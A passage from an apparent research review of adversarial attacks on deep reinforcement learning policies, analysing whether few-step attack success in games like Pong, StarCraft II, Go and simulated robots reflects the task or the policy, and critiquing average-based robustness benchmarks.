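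The attack results from Cheng and colleagues are more useful. They followed the method of an earlier explanation system called EDGE. Grushin and colleagues describe that method as forcing random actions at chosen steps instead of perturbing the observation. The table gives the drop in the agent's winning rate, in percentage points. The last column is for steps chosen by the estimated value of the state, as Kos and Song did.

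| Game | Top 10% of steps | Top 30% of steps | 10% of steps with highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (board game) | 88.7 | 98.3 | 18.0 |
| Pong | 84.9 | 86.9 | 0.4 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 97.0 | 77.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated robots) | 35.9 | 61.9 | 14.8 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 85.5 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | 29.9 | 34.5 | 18.6 |
| Kick-And-Defend (simulated robots) | 28.4 | 74.1 | 24.6 |

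In Pong, where each round was a single point, the policy normally won about 91% of rounds. Random actions at the top 10% of steps removed nearly all of those wins, and randomizing another 20% of steps had little further effect. The same number of random actions at high-value steps did almost no harm.

This result helps explain why Yu and colleagues found that perturbing high-value steps in Pong did no more damage than perturbing random steps. Their perturbations might not have changed the action at those high-value steps. Forcing the action rules out that possibility, at least for the policy that Cheng and colleagues tested.

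In StarCraft II, by contrast, both ways of choosing steps eliminated most of the agent's wins, and the difference between them was small compared with the variation between repeated experiments. Many different sets of errors may be enough to lose that game, as in the made-up task C. StarCraft II looks similar to Pong in the first column alone, but timing mattered far less in StarCraft II.

Performance in Connect 4 and the two robot contests fell much more at 30% than at 10%, so the important steps weren't confined to the top tenth. But neither comparison includes a matched random control.

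### Advice at important moments

An experimenter can also replace bad actions with good ones. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a trained agent advise one that was still learning, but only a fixed number of times. The teacher measured the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action,

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

This measure uses the teacher's own values, so it doesn't depend on the student's weaknesses. It therefore estimates how decisive a state is, and its accuracy depends on how well the teacher knows the game.

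In Pac-Man, where one turn can lead the player into a ghost, the measure had sharp peaks separated by long stretches of low values. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the contrasts were weaker. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times in Pac-Man and 100 times in Mountain Car. Both limits were lower than the number of steps in one well-played episode, while the students trained for hundreds of episodes.

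Students learned slightly faster if the teacher saved its advice for important states instead of giving it all at the start. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six teacher-student pairings in Pac-Man and all four in Mountain Car. However, Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which favours the method that uses a threshold. Saving advice for important states where the student was about to make a mistake worked even better in most pairings.

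For the stronger Pac-Man students with equally strong teachers, the best threshold spread the 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 episodes, or about 50 per episode, which is 2.5% of the steps in a well-played episode. When the teacher corrected only mistakes, the advice lasted 100 episodes and covered about 0.5% of steps. These percentages describe the advice schedules that taught best, and the remaining steps may still have mattered to the score. Torrey and Taylor tested the students without advice, so the experiment measures what the students had learned and only indirectly how much return depended on the chosen moments.

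### Do the same tasks stand out under attack?

If attacks succeed with few perturbations because few steps matter, the games where the policy matters at the fewest steps should be the easiest to attack with few perturbations. Four Atari games allow a rough comparison between the shares of steps where the policy matters, as found by Pouget and colleagues, and the attack rates of Yu and colleagues' learned attacker.

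| Game | Steps the policy had to control to keep 90% of return | Steps the learned attacker perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 42% | 3.9% |
| Space Invaders | 93% | 10.3% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 13.5% |
| Riverraid | 99% | 17.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, apart from the near tie between Space Invaders and Seaquest. Pong also stands out in Cheng and colleagues' results. But four games are too few to establish a pattern, the policies differed, and the first column depends on the default action. The largest contrast in the table, between Pong and Space Invaders, disappears when the default is random actions, with Pong needing the policy at 96% of steps and Space Invaders at 95%.

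The columns also measure different things, which is why their figures are so far apart. A task can require good play at most steps and still be lost through errors at only a few. Suppose a Pong policy has to move the paddle correctly at ten steps to return a ball, and any two errors among them, consecutive or not, cause a miss. A pruned policy may then need to follow the original at nearly all ten steps to keep the point, while an attacker can take the point away by changing the action at two.

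CartPole shows that the reverse is also possible. In Pouget and colleagues' experiments, the agent needed its policy at a smaller share of steps in CartPole than in any other environment. Yet when Cheng and colleagues forced random actions at the top 10% of steps, the agent's return fell by only about 128 out of a maximum of 500. Perhaps the policy can make a missed correction a step or two later, before the pole tips too far.

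Sun and colleagues' attacker toppled a similar pole by attacking only two steps, but it chose both the wrong actions and their timing to do damage, whereas a random push often does little harm. The same difference may explain why simulated robots, which needed the fewest attacked steps in Sun and colleagues' experiments, don't stand out in Cheng and colleagues' table. These results support a link between concentration and few-step attacks within Atari, mostly because of Pong, but not across all kinds of task.

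### How the replacement action shapes the result

A step looks important only if the replacement action is worse than the policy's own. In MiniGrid, Pouget and colleagues found that the important states were mostly those where the agent had to turn. Their replacement was to repeat the previous action, which changed nothing when the agent was walking in a straight line. If the replacement had been to turn left, walking straight would have looked important too.

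Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice of default doesn't affect their findings, because it made little difference in most games. That is reasonable for their purpose of showing that they could simplify policies, but the choice matters a great deal for measuring concentration. Pong, Breakout and CartPole were among the most concentrated tasks under one default and much less concentrated under the other. Phoenix changed in the opposite direction, from 97% to 71%.

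Random actions also understate what an attacker could do. Pong's six actions have three distinct effects, so a random action has a one in three chance of having the same effect as the policy's choice. Suppose the paddle misses only if it moves the wrong way twice in a row. Two random actions will do that one time in nine, for an average loss of 0.11 points, while an attacker who controls both actions wins the point every time. Cheng and colleagues exclude the policy's own action when they train their second network, which partly solves this problem.

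A longer run of random actions is more likely to include a harmful combination, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If 16 random actions starting at step 100 lose a point, the decisive moment could be anywhere in the run. The damage can also come after the run ends. In Pong, Grushin and colleagues found that their APE-X policy sometimes became "confused" by a run of random actions, lost a point, and then lost another after it regained control. In some cases, the second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

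The second point is a clear case of poor recovery, because the ball had gone back into play and a policy that normally wins almost every point should have been able to return it. The measured criticality of the step where the random actions began includes both points, so a weakness of the policy would make that step look more decisive than it is.

### Letting a better player take over

To separate the two causes, an experimenter would let a near-optimal player finish the game after the forced error. From one saved state $s$, this takes four sets of runs. The policy under test continues once without the error and once after it, which gives $V^\pi(s)$ and $Q^\pi(s,a')$. A much better player $e$ then does the same, which gives $V^e(s)$ and $Q^e(s,a')$. The task's share is approximately

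$$V^e(s)-Q^e(s,a'),$$

and the rest of the policy's loss is the recovery share. If the better player loses as much as the policy, the state is decisive. If it loses almost nothing, the policy recovered badly.

Grushin and colleagues considered defining criticality in terms of an optimal policy, which would make it depend only on the environment. They rejected this as impractical because finding even a near-optimal policy can be intractable. That objection is fair for Beam Rider, where their own policies reached only an intermediate level, but weaker for Pong, where they already had two policies that won nearly every point. They could have reloaded the game from the end of a run of random actions and switched from the APE-X policy to the A3C policy. If A3C didn't lose the second point, the failure would be specific to the APE-X policy.

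A player with a high average return can still be weak in the positions that follow an error, because it may rarely have seen them. If the better player is also weak there, $Q^e(s,a')$ is too low and the state looks more decisive than it is. One remedy is to let several strong players continue from each position and keep the highest average return. Another is to train the better player from positions that follow an error before the test.

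Some of Cheng and colleagues' games avoid this problem. Connect 4 and Tic-Tac-Toe are solved, so a computer can work out the result of perfect play from any position. If a position is still winning after the forced moves and the agent goes on to lose, the loss is due to poor recovery. A theoretically lost position is harder to judge, because a good player might still beat an imperfect opponent from there.

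None of the four studies ran this test. Torrey and Taylor came close by having a better player step in at selected moments, but that player supplied only one action at a time and the student then played on. Their experiment therefore shows the value of good advice, but not whether an error was recoverable.

*StateMask* (Cheng and colleagues) replayed games up to the start of the most critical stretch and trained the policy further from there. The policy's winning rate rose by 1.9 percentage points in Pong and 2.4 in both Connect 4 and You-Shall-Not-Pass. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also used explanation methods to choose additional starting states for training. Better play from these states would show that the policy had room to improve at critical moments. However, the retraining in *StateMask* starts before the critical actions, so the improved policy may have learned to avoid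 the error instead of recovering from it. To distinguish the two, an experiment could start the improved policy just after a forced error and compare its return with the original policy's from the same position.

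## Comparing policies on the same task

If the task alone determined where policies are fragile, policies that play a game equally well should fail at the same moments and after about the same number of perturbed steps. Most comparisons between policies measure how much damage an attack does but not when the damage occurs, so they test the prediction about the number of steps better than the one about the moments of failure.

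### Different training algorithms

Lin and colleagues found DQN policies more vulnerable than A3C policies in most of their five games, though not in Pong. A3C generally scores higher in Atari games, so they suggested that stronger agents may also be more robust.

This suggests that the task is not the only cause, but it may have little to do with concentration. Huang and colleagues also found that DQN policies were the most susceptible when they perturbed every step, so a small perturbation may flip a DQN policy's actions more easily at any step.

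The preference rule also measures something different in each kind of policy. DQN's probabilities come from value estimates, so a large gap between two of them suggests that the choice of action matters a lot. A gap between A3C's probabilities shows only how firmly the policy prefers one action, which poorly predicted the damage an error would do in Sun and colleagues' driving test. The rule may therefore pick better moments to attack DQN, which would make DQN policies look more fragile than they are.

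The softmax that turns DQN's value estimates into probabilities probably also contributed to the gap between DQN and PPO that Qu and colleagues found in Breakout. With four actions, as in Breakout, a DQN policy's entropy falls below 0.3, for example, only if its value estimate for the best action is about 3.4 reward units above each of the others. A PPO policy outputs probabilities directly, so it can give a probability close to 1 to an action that is barely better than the rest. The same threshold can therefore select PPO frames where an error would do no harm, and an attacker who chose frames as well for PPO as for DQN might need far fewer than the 27 altered for PPO.

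In another experiment, Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the average entropy over all frames, which should remove much of this problem if they averaged separately for each policy. In Space Invaders, the A2C policy scored higher than the DQN policy without an attack, but its return fell faster as they altered more pixels. This is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues suggested. In Breakout, altering a single pixel in the selected frames reduced the return of all four algorithms' policies by more than half.

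Neither study settles whether one algorithm produces more concentrated fragility than another. A fairer test would choose which moments to perturb by replaying the game from saved states and measuring the damage, perturb the same number of steps for each policy, and include several training runs per algorithm.

### Policies trained on perturbed inputs

Retraining a policy and attacking it again holds more constant, because the game and usually the learning algorithm stay the same. Kos and Song continued training their A3C policy for Pong while adding random noise or gradient-based perturbations to every frame. They then froze the policy and attacked it. With strong enough noise or perturbations during retraining, the policy kept playing well under attacks that had defeated it before, even though the game's decisive states had not changed. It also played well under perturbations much larger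 or smaller than the ones it had trained on.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) repeated this kind of retraining with PPO in three other games. It also tested a method that perturbs the policy's observations throughout training instead of only in a later stage. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels at every step. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any of three attacks. Each figure covers five separately trained policies.

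| Game | Standard training | Retraining in the style of Kos and Song | Perturbed throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 → −8.9 | 98.0 → 97.5 | 98.2 → 97.6 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 → 63 | 2,408 → 1,975 | 2,719 → 2,558 |
| Carnival | 4,387 → 524 | 3,918 → 3,743 | 4,586 → 4,506 |

These attacks perturbed every step. A perfect attacker allowed to perturb every step could also choose to leave most of them alone, so limiting it to five steps can never increase the damage. If such an attacker could lower the retrained Boxing policy's score by only half a point, perturbing five well-chosen steps could not lower it further.

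However, Wang's attacks choose each perturbation separately and aren't perfect. Results from He and colleagues show that leaving steps out can make a flawed attack stronger. A few-step attack could therefore still ruin these policies, though Wang's figures make that less likely.

He and colleagues attacked adversarially trained Pong policies. The preference rule did little damage, and the coordinated attack on every step did much more. The policies clearly still had some weakness after training, but exploiting it took more perturbed steps, better coordination or both. A learned attacker like that of Yu and colleagues would be a harder test because it searches for the steps where perturbations do the most damage.

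#### Do the weak spots disappear or move?

Kos and Song also mapped the action choices around a Pong frame for two retrained policies. The regions were still fragmented and seemed even more so than before retraining, which is odd because the retrained policies were harder to attack.

Kos and Song's plotting method may explain part of the fragmentation in their maps. An A3C policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so they sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. Suppose a network gave two actions probabilities of 60% and 40% everywhere on the map. The less likely action would still be the most common at about 29% of the points, so the map would look fragmented even though the network's output never changed. Retraining on noisy images might well make a policy less certain on some frames, which would strengthen this effect. Plotting the most probable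 action instead would avoid it.

Wang's measurements cover far more of each game. Wang ran the attack from 50 random starting points on each of 50,000 randomly selected states per game, then compared the resulting action probabilities with each other. They often differed widely for standard PPO policies, but almost never did for the policies perturbed throughout training. If the weak spots had moved to other states, they should still have shown up in a sample this large.

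This evidence has two gaps. Wang compared the perturbed outputs with each other, not with the output on the clean image, so a state where all 50 attacks led to the same wrong action would look stable. Rare unstable states are also easy to overlook in a plot of the whole distribution. If one state in 1,000 remained unstable, the sample would contain about 50 of them, and a 1,000-step episode would contain about one, which may be enough for an attacker.

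A policy's fragility can become more concentrated even as the total damage an attacker can do shrinks. Suppose an attacker can fool a policy at any of 100 steps. Errors at ten of them lose 5 points each, errors at the other 90 lose half a point each, and the losses add up to 95 points. The two worst steps account for about 11% of that total. If retraining makes every step safe except two of the 5-point steps, the attacker can destroy only 10 points, but those two steps now account for all of the loss.

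A higher return under attack also doesn't show whether the policy has become harder to fool or better at recovering from errors. It may have become both, because perturbations during training make it commit errors and then play on from unusual positions. An experimenter could separate the two effects by forcing the same wrong actions on the original and the retrained policy. If the forced errors reduce both policies' returns by the same amount, the retrained policy has only become harder to fool.

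### One perturbation for many states

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that the same perturbation can work almost everywhere, so a low attack count doesn't necessarily mean that a network misreads its input at only a few moments. Korkmaz picked one random state, computed a small perturbation that changed the policy's action there, and added it unchanged to every observation in a different episode.

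Korkmaz tested perturbations on policies trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, in six Atari games. Damage was measured on a scale where 0 means the usual score and 1 means the score from taking the worst action at every step. With one of the two methods for computing perturbations, the damage was 1.0 in Pong and 0.96 in Road Runner, while random noise of the same size caused less than 0.05 in both. A perturbation computed in a different game still caused damage of 0.95 in Pong and 0.82 in Road Runner.

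If the same perturbation changes a policy's choice in many different states of a game, the network is easy to fool in more than a few states. When an attack in that game needs to perturb only a few steps, there must be another reason, such as how much the outcome depends on those steps or the policy's failure to recover from them.

Perturbing every step with the same image can do damage that a few perturbations can't. In James Bond, perturbations computed afresh for each state caused damage of only 0.10, while a single perturbation taken from another episode and used at every step caused 0.61. The fresh perturbations made the policy choose different wrong actions from state to state, whereas the reused one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Korkmaz's experiments don't show how much damage the same perturbation would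 do at only five steps.

Korkmaz also tested policies trained with SA-DDQN, a method designed to resist attacks, using perturbations computed on undefended policies. The damage was 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.0 in Pong, compared with at most 0.06 from random noise. Korkmaz chose the size of the perturbations so that random noise of that size would do little harm. That size may have exceeded the limit the defended policies were trained against, so the results don't necessarily show that the defence fails within that limit.

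Korkmaz's explanation lies between the task and the individual policy. The images in these games may contain features that help a network choose good actions but that a tiny change can alter. Networks trained on the same images would learn to rely on these features, so a second training run would produce a policy with the same flaw. The flaw still wouldn't be part of the task in the sense used here, since a player who ignored those features would do just as well.

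Some perturbations also worked in different games, so the cause may be something the games share, such as the image format or the network design. Korkmaz found consistent results across several DQN variants, but the variants are closely related, and a very different network might not have the same weakness.

### Starting from another policy's positions

An experimenter can test a policy's recovery without altering its observations or actions by placing it in a state it would not normally reach. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) does this with simulated robots. One policy controls the robot first, and a separately trained policy takes over partway through the run.

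The experiment used 160 policies, ten for each combination of four training methods and four robots. Each policy was run 200 times, and five states were sampled from each run in the better half. Other policies were then started from these states. A policy counted as failing if the simulator ended the episode within a set number of steps, usually because the robot had fallen. The policy that had produced a state rarely failed from it, so nearly all the states were manageable.

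The table shows failure rates from positions reached by PPO policies. "Robust PPO" means PPO trained to withstand perturbed observations.

| Robot | The PPO policy that reached the position | Other PPO policies | Robust PPO | SAC | SAC with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 63.2% | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
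| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | not reported |

The failures on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper are mostly failures to recover. Another policy could usually carry on from the same position, so the fall was avoidable. Lan and colleagues observed that each SAC policy kept the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. A policy that takes over has to move the robot into its own usual posture without letting it fall, which it may never have done in training.

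The body also matters. Ant has four legs and rarely falls, and no combination of algorithms failed on it more than about 10% of the time. The same algorithms failed 34% to 96% of the time on Humanoid.

Even so, the last column shows that much of the failure on the other robots is avoidable. Lan and colleagues produced those policies by sometimes restarting SAC's training runs from states the policy had visited earlier and where it now expected a low return. They kept the physics and the total amount of training the same. On Humanoid, the failure rate from PPO positions fell from 48.8% to 10.0%, and the average return from ordinary starts rose slightly, from 5,650 to 5,899.

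Policies trained with the same algorithm also differed a lot. When one SAC policy took over from another on Humanoid, the failure rate averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. A comparison of two algorithms using one policy from each could therefore mostly reflect which training runs the experimenters happened to pick.

Training against perturbed observations did not reliably help with unfamiliar positions. It lowered PPO's failure rate on Humanoid and Hopper but raised it slightly on Walker2d. If adversarial training improves recovery, the improvement may not extend far beyond the positions that the perturbations produced during training.

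Robust training may also change which positions the policy visits. On Humanoid, every type of policy had the most trouble taking over from positions reached by robust PPO policies. Even other robust PPO policies failed from 77% of these positions, while the policies that had reached them failed only 0.1% of the time. A robust policy may therefore keep to its own narrow range of movements, and its good score is little evidence of how it would cope outside that range.

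We can't infer from these results how often a single perturbed step would make a robot fall. Lan and colleagues plotted the positions of six Humanoid policies and found almost no overlap, so one policy's positions can be very far from those familiar to another. One wrong action usually leaves the robot much closer to its own path. The experiment does show, though, that a policy with an excellent score can be weak in a large share of manageable positions, not only in a few.

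A stronger policy can take over after a forced error to test whether the position is still recoverable. On Humanoid, another PPO policy would fail from most positions even if recovery were possible, so a policy trained from varied starts would be a much better choice.

### Extra stones in Go

Some of the same researchers ran a comparison in Go that checks directly whether the best move has changed. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two irrelevant stones to positions from recorded games and looked for cases where a program then chose a losing move. The stones really are on the board, so these aren't strictly observation perturbations, but they serve a similar purpose because the right move stays the same.

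The programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that examines possible continuations. Lan and colleagues used a version of KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they tested, as a referee and gave it more search steps, or simulations, than the programs under attack. The added stones could change the referee's estimated chance of winning by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original move had to remain good, and the new move had to lower the chance of winning by at least 0.5, with or without the extra stones.

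According to the referee, every success is therefore a decisive position in which the program also plays the wrong move. In one example, Black could kill a group of white stones, but after Lan and colleagues added two meaningless stones, KataGo played to rescue four black stones instead, for a much smaller gain.

When the four programs used only their networks, two-stone attacks produced a losing move in 92% to 97% of games for each program. The share fell to between 82% and 93% when Lan and colleagues required a drop of at least 0.7. KataGo was the hardest to mislead about moves, which fits the idea that stronger players are more robust. But when the attacks targeted the estimated chance of winning, the order of robustness no longer followed playing strength.

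These percentages count games with at least one vulnerable position. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions to search on average, so finding a vulnerable one in 92% of games doesn't mean the program is usually easy to mislead. Lan and colleagues also had no way to steer a program into these positions during a real game.

Adding search changes how the program plays without changing its network or the rules. In AlphaGo Zero's recorded games, one-stone attacks on KataGo's chosen move succeeded in 84% of games with the network alone and 21% with 50 simulations. The success rate of two-stone attacks fell from 100% to 68%. (The paper's summary gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results list that figure for attacks on the estimated chance of winning.) A little search could make the program more vulnerable, though, since one-stone attacks succeeded in every game with five simulations.

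Lan and colleagues also found that the networks rely too much on the most recent move when choosing the next one. Averaging KataGo's output over two orderings of the same recent moves lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58% without retraining. This is a flaw in the policy, because the order in which the stones were played rarely affects the best move.

Much weaker human players often spotted the programs' mistakes easily. Three amateurs reviewed a sample of the altered positions and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. When shown the original move as a hint, they recognised as mistakes all the losing moves that a network made without search and 70% of those made with search. A decisive position therefore doesn't have to be fragile, even for a much weaker player.

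The game itself still affected how often attacks succeeded. Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo's network on games between a strong version of the program and a weaker one. When the weaker version used only five simulations, one-stone attacks on the chosen move failed in all 20 games. The attacks succeeded more often as the weaker side got stronger. When one player is far ahead, many moves still win, so even a program that is easy to mislead has few opportunities to make a losing move.

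### The case for each explanation

For a single perturbed step, the parts of the loss fit into a simple formula. Let $f(s,a')$ be 1 if an allowed perturbation can make the policy choose the wrong action $a'$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $T$ be the task's share of the loss and $R$ the recovery share. The largest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the observation in $s$ is then

$$\max_{a'}\; f(s,a')\,\big[T(s,a')+R(s,a')\big].$$

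Training can change $f$ and $R$ but not $T$. A missed ball in Pong, for example, loses a point however the policy was trained. Someone who thinks the task is mainly responsible can therefore accept that policies differ widely in robustness and still claim that the remaining damage tends to occur where $T$ is large. The lopsided Go games support this view, because attacks on the same network failed when less depended on any one move. The low failure rates on Ant support a related claim, that some tasks require little skill at recovery.

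Fragility can be attributed to the policy because, even in a task with large values of $T$, an attacker has nothing to exploit if $f$ is zero at the states where $T$ is large. In Boxing, Wang's standard policies lost everything, while the retrained ones lost almost nothing under the same rules. On Humanoid, varied starts reduced SAC's failures from PPO positions by a factor of five, so recovery improved although the body was unchanged. In the Go study, amateurs weren't fooled by positions that misled a far stronger player.

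The evidence suggests that how much damage an attack can do depends more on the policy than on the task. Changes in training or search produced large differences on the same task, so the task does not make a low attack count unavoidable.

The task is a more plausible explanation for where the damage occurs in some games. In Pong and Go, attacks succeed where the stakes are high and the network is easy to fool, and removing either condition would protect the agent. In Humanoid, by contrast, PPO policies failed from most of the unfamiliar positions they were given, which suggests that they are generally poor at recovering. An attacker could then succeed by perturbing only a few steps, even though no small set of states was responsible for the policy's fragility.

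A more direct test would give several policies the same saved positions and check whether they fail at the same ones. The four Go programs would suit this test because Lan and colleagues attacked all of them on the same games. For each program, most games contained a vulnerable position, but these positions may have differed between programs.

Even a large overlap in the states where the policies fail wouldn't prove that the task was responsible, since Korkmaz's results suggest that separately trained networks can share a flaw in how they process their input. The experimenter would also have to force the same wrong actions in states where the policies did not fail. If those actions reduced the return just as much, the harm done by a wrong action couldn't explain why the policies failed together in the other states, and a shared flaw would be the more likely reason.

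## What average robustness scores miss

Researchers usually compare policies by a single score, such as average return under attack. Ilahi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the literature had no adequate way to measure the robustness of these policies. Researchers have since built shared benchmarks, but most of the scores are still averages, and an average can look good even if one wrong action in a decisive state would ruin the episode.

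### Three common scores

The simplest robustness score is the mean return when random noise is added to every observation. A second score uses adversarial perturbations instead of random noise. A third, the flip rate, is the share of steps at which a perturbation changes the policy's action.

Two made-up tasks show what average robustness scores miss. In both, an episode lasts 500 steps and the policy gets a return of 100 without interference. In the first task, a wrong action at any of five decisive steps reduces the return to zero, and actions at the other 495 steps don't affect it. An attacker can flip the policy's action only at those five steps. In the second task, each correct action adds 0.2 to the return, and the attacker can flip the action at any step. In both tasks, random noise has a 1% chance of flipping each action that the attacker can flip.

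| Score | Five decisive steps | Even reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return under random noise | 95.1 | 99 |
| Mean return with every step attacked | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate under attack | 1% | 100% |
| Mean return with five random steps attacked | 95.1 | 99 |
| Return with five chosen steps attacked | 0 | 99 |

Five random steps miss all the decisive ones with probability

$$\binom{495}{5}\Big/\binom{500}{5}\approx 0.951,$$

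so about 95% of episodes are unharmed. The noise test gives almost the same figure, because each decisive action again has a 1% chance of going wrong. Neither score suggests that an attacker could reduce the return to 0 by perturbing a single step.

Attacking every step shows that the first policy's score can fall to 0, but the second policy's score does too. As with tasks A and B, protecting five steps would save only the first policy.

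The flip rate is the most misleading of the three because it makes the first policy look 100 times as robust as the second. It can also rank two policies in the wrong order on the same task. If an attacker could flip another policy's action at all 495 harmless steps of the first task but at none of the decisive ones, that policy would have a flip rate of 99% but lose no reward.

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured something close to a flip rate in real games. At each step, they calculated a size below which no perturbation can change the policy's action. Their "certified ratio" is the share of steps at which this guaranteed size reaches a chosen level, so one minus the ratio is an upper limit on the flip rate. In Pong, the guaranteed size rose and fell periodically, in a similar pattern for every training method they tested. Their example of a "confident state" is one where the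 ball is flying towards the paddle.

If Pong policies are hardest to fool as the ball approaches, many of the easy flips happen when they do no harm, so the flip rate overstates the danger. The shared pattern also suggests that the task influences both when a policy is easy to fool and how much harm an error does.

### What recent benchmarks report

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, using DQN, PPO and SAC policies in a lunar-landing game and a motorway simulator. They perturbed the observations at every step, using five sizes from 0 to 0.05, and plotted the return against perturbation size. Their score is the area under this curve divided by the area for an unattacked policy, so 1 means no loss.

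Averaging over perturbation sizes can hide a collapse. A policy that keeps its full return up to a size of 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75. Dividing by the unattacked return also makes the score misleading when that return is low. The undefended lunar-landing PPO policy scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, because the policy was so weak that small perturbations sometimes helped it. On the motorway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence, but a policy that ignored its observations would get the same score.

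The choice of score can also affect which defence looks best. Replacing each observation with the median of the last five should largely remove a large error in a single observation, but in the lunar-landing game this defence usually helped less than averaging the last three. Mohan and colleagues explain that their perturbations are related from step to step, so they don't stand out as isolated errors. The ranking might well reverse against an attacker limited to a few scattered steps, but the benchmark doesn't vary the number of attacked steps.

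Benchmarks on MuJoCo robots use stronger attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies against three kinds of learned attack, at the perturbation sizes that earlier studies used for each robot. The researchers trained separate attackers for each policy and reported, for each training method, the policy that did best under attack. Another training run with the same method might do much worse.

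### Why a better attacker can lower the score

A return measured under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the best settings for training an attacker against one policy often produced a weak attacker against another. A policy can therefore look robust because nobody found the right settings for attacking it.

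Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each policy, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Suppose only one combination of settings in 100 exposes a policy's weakness and the tester picks settings at random. The chance that every attacker misses the weakness is then about 74% with 30 attackers, about 13% with 200, and close to zero with 2,328.

Testing many attackers has a smaller drawback. If each attacker plays only a few episodes, the lowest average will partly reflect bad luck for the policy. The tester can correct for this by running the strongest attacker again on new episodes.

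A good score against one family of attacks is weak evidence of robustness to other families, even when the test includes many attacks of the same type. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz in which Atari policies trained with leading defences remained vulnerable to perturbation directions that don't depend on the policy.

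### The return for each number of perturbed steps

A plot of the $k$-step worst-case return against $k$ would be more informative. The curve drops from 100 to 0 at $k=1$ in the made-up task with five decisive steps, but falls by only 0.2 per step in the task with even reward.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, proposed two scores that can be read off this curve. "Resilience" is the fewest perturbations that cause the greatest possible loss, and "robustness" is the greatest loss that a fixed number of perturbations can cause.

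The experimenters tested DQN, A2C and PPO policies in CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. A second network, the attacker, learned when to interfere. Whenever it did, the experimenters assumed the attack succeeded and forced the agent to take the action that the policy rated lowest. Each interference reduced the attacker's reward by 1, and at the end of the episode the attacker received the return that the policy had lost.

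| Policy | Perturbations for near-total loss | Loss in that test | Loss with about five perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

The policies look similar by the first score and very different by the second, possibly because the first score mostly reflects the physics. To cause the greatest loss, the attacker has to topple the pole as early as it can, and that takes several wrong pushes whatever the policy. After only five pushes, the pole may still be upright, and the return then depends on whether the policy can recover. If this explanation is right, DQN was the worst at recovering.

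The figures for five perturbations are less certain than the others. The published procedure penalizes the attacker more for perturbations beyond the fifth but does not clearly forbid them. Behzadan and Hsu also took these figures from training, at points where the attacker seemed to have settled on about five.

A loss of 491 out of 500 means the attacked episode lasted about nine steps, and the attacker perturbed about seven of them. Those seven steps are 1.4% of a normal episode but more than three quarters of the attacked one. The perturbations came in a burst at the start, so the result is not evidence that CartPole has seven separate decisive moments.

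Behzadan and Hsu point out that most of the perturbations came early, which contradicts the assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues that attacks work best near the end. But in CartPole, as in Hopper, falling early loses more reward than falling late, so the opening states may be no more fragile than later ones.

They call their result a loose lower bound on resilience. Forcing the action makes the count too low, since a real perturbation might fail, but an imperfectly trained attacker makes it too high, so the count isn't a reliable bound in either direction.

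To measure concentration, a benchmark would need a second curve for attacks on the same number of randomly chosen steps. In the task with five decisive steps, attacking 25 random steps leaves an average return of about 77, and attacking 100 leaves about 33. Attacking deliberately chosen steps leaves 0 in both cases. The gap between the curves shows how much of the damage depends on timing, and there is no gap when the reward is spread evenly across steps.

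Following Andam and colleagues' advice would take a lot of compute, because a tester would need to train many attackers for each value of $k$. Even so, testing a few values, such as 1, 5 and 25, would be more informative than reporting another average with every step attacked.

### Bad episodes and rare failures

A mean also hides how the losses are spread over episodes. In the task with five decisive steps, a mean of 95.1 doesn't describe any actual episode, because every episode returns either 100 or 0. A tail average such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. If $q(u)$ is the return below which a share $u$ of episodes falls, then

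$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du.$$

With five random perturbations, 4.9% of episodes return 0, so the average of the worst 5% is about 1.6. In the task with even reward, every episode returns 99, so the average of the worst 5% is also 99.

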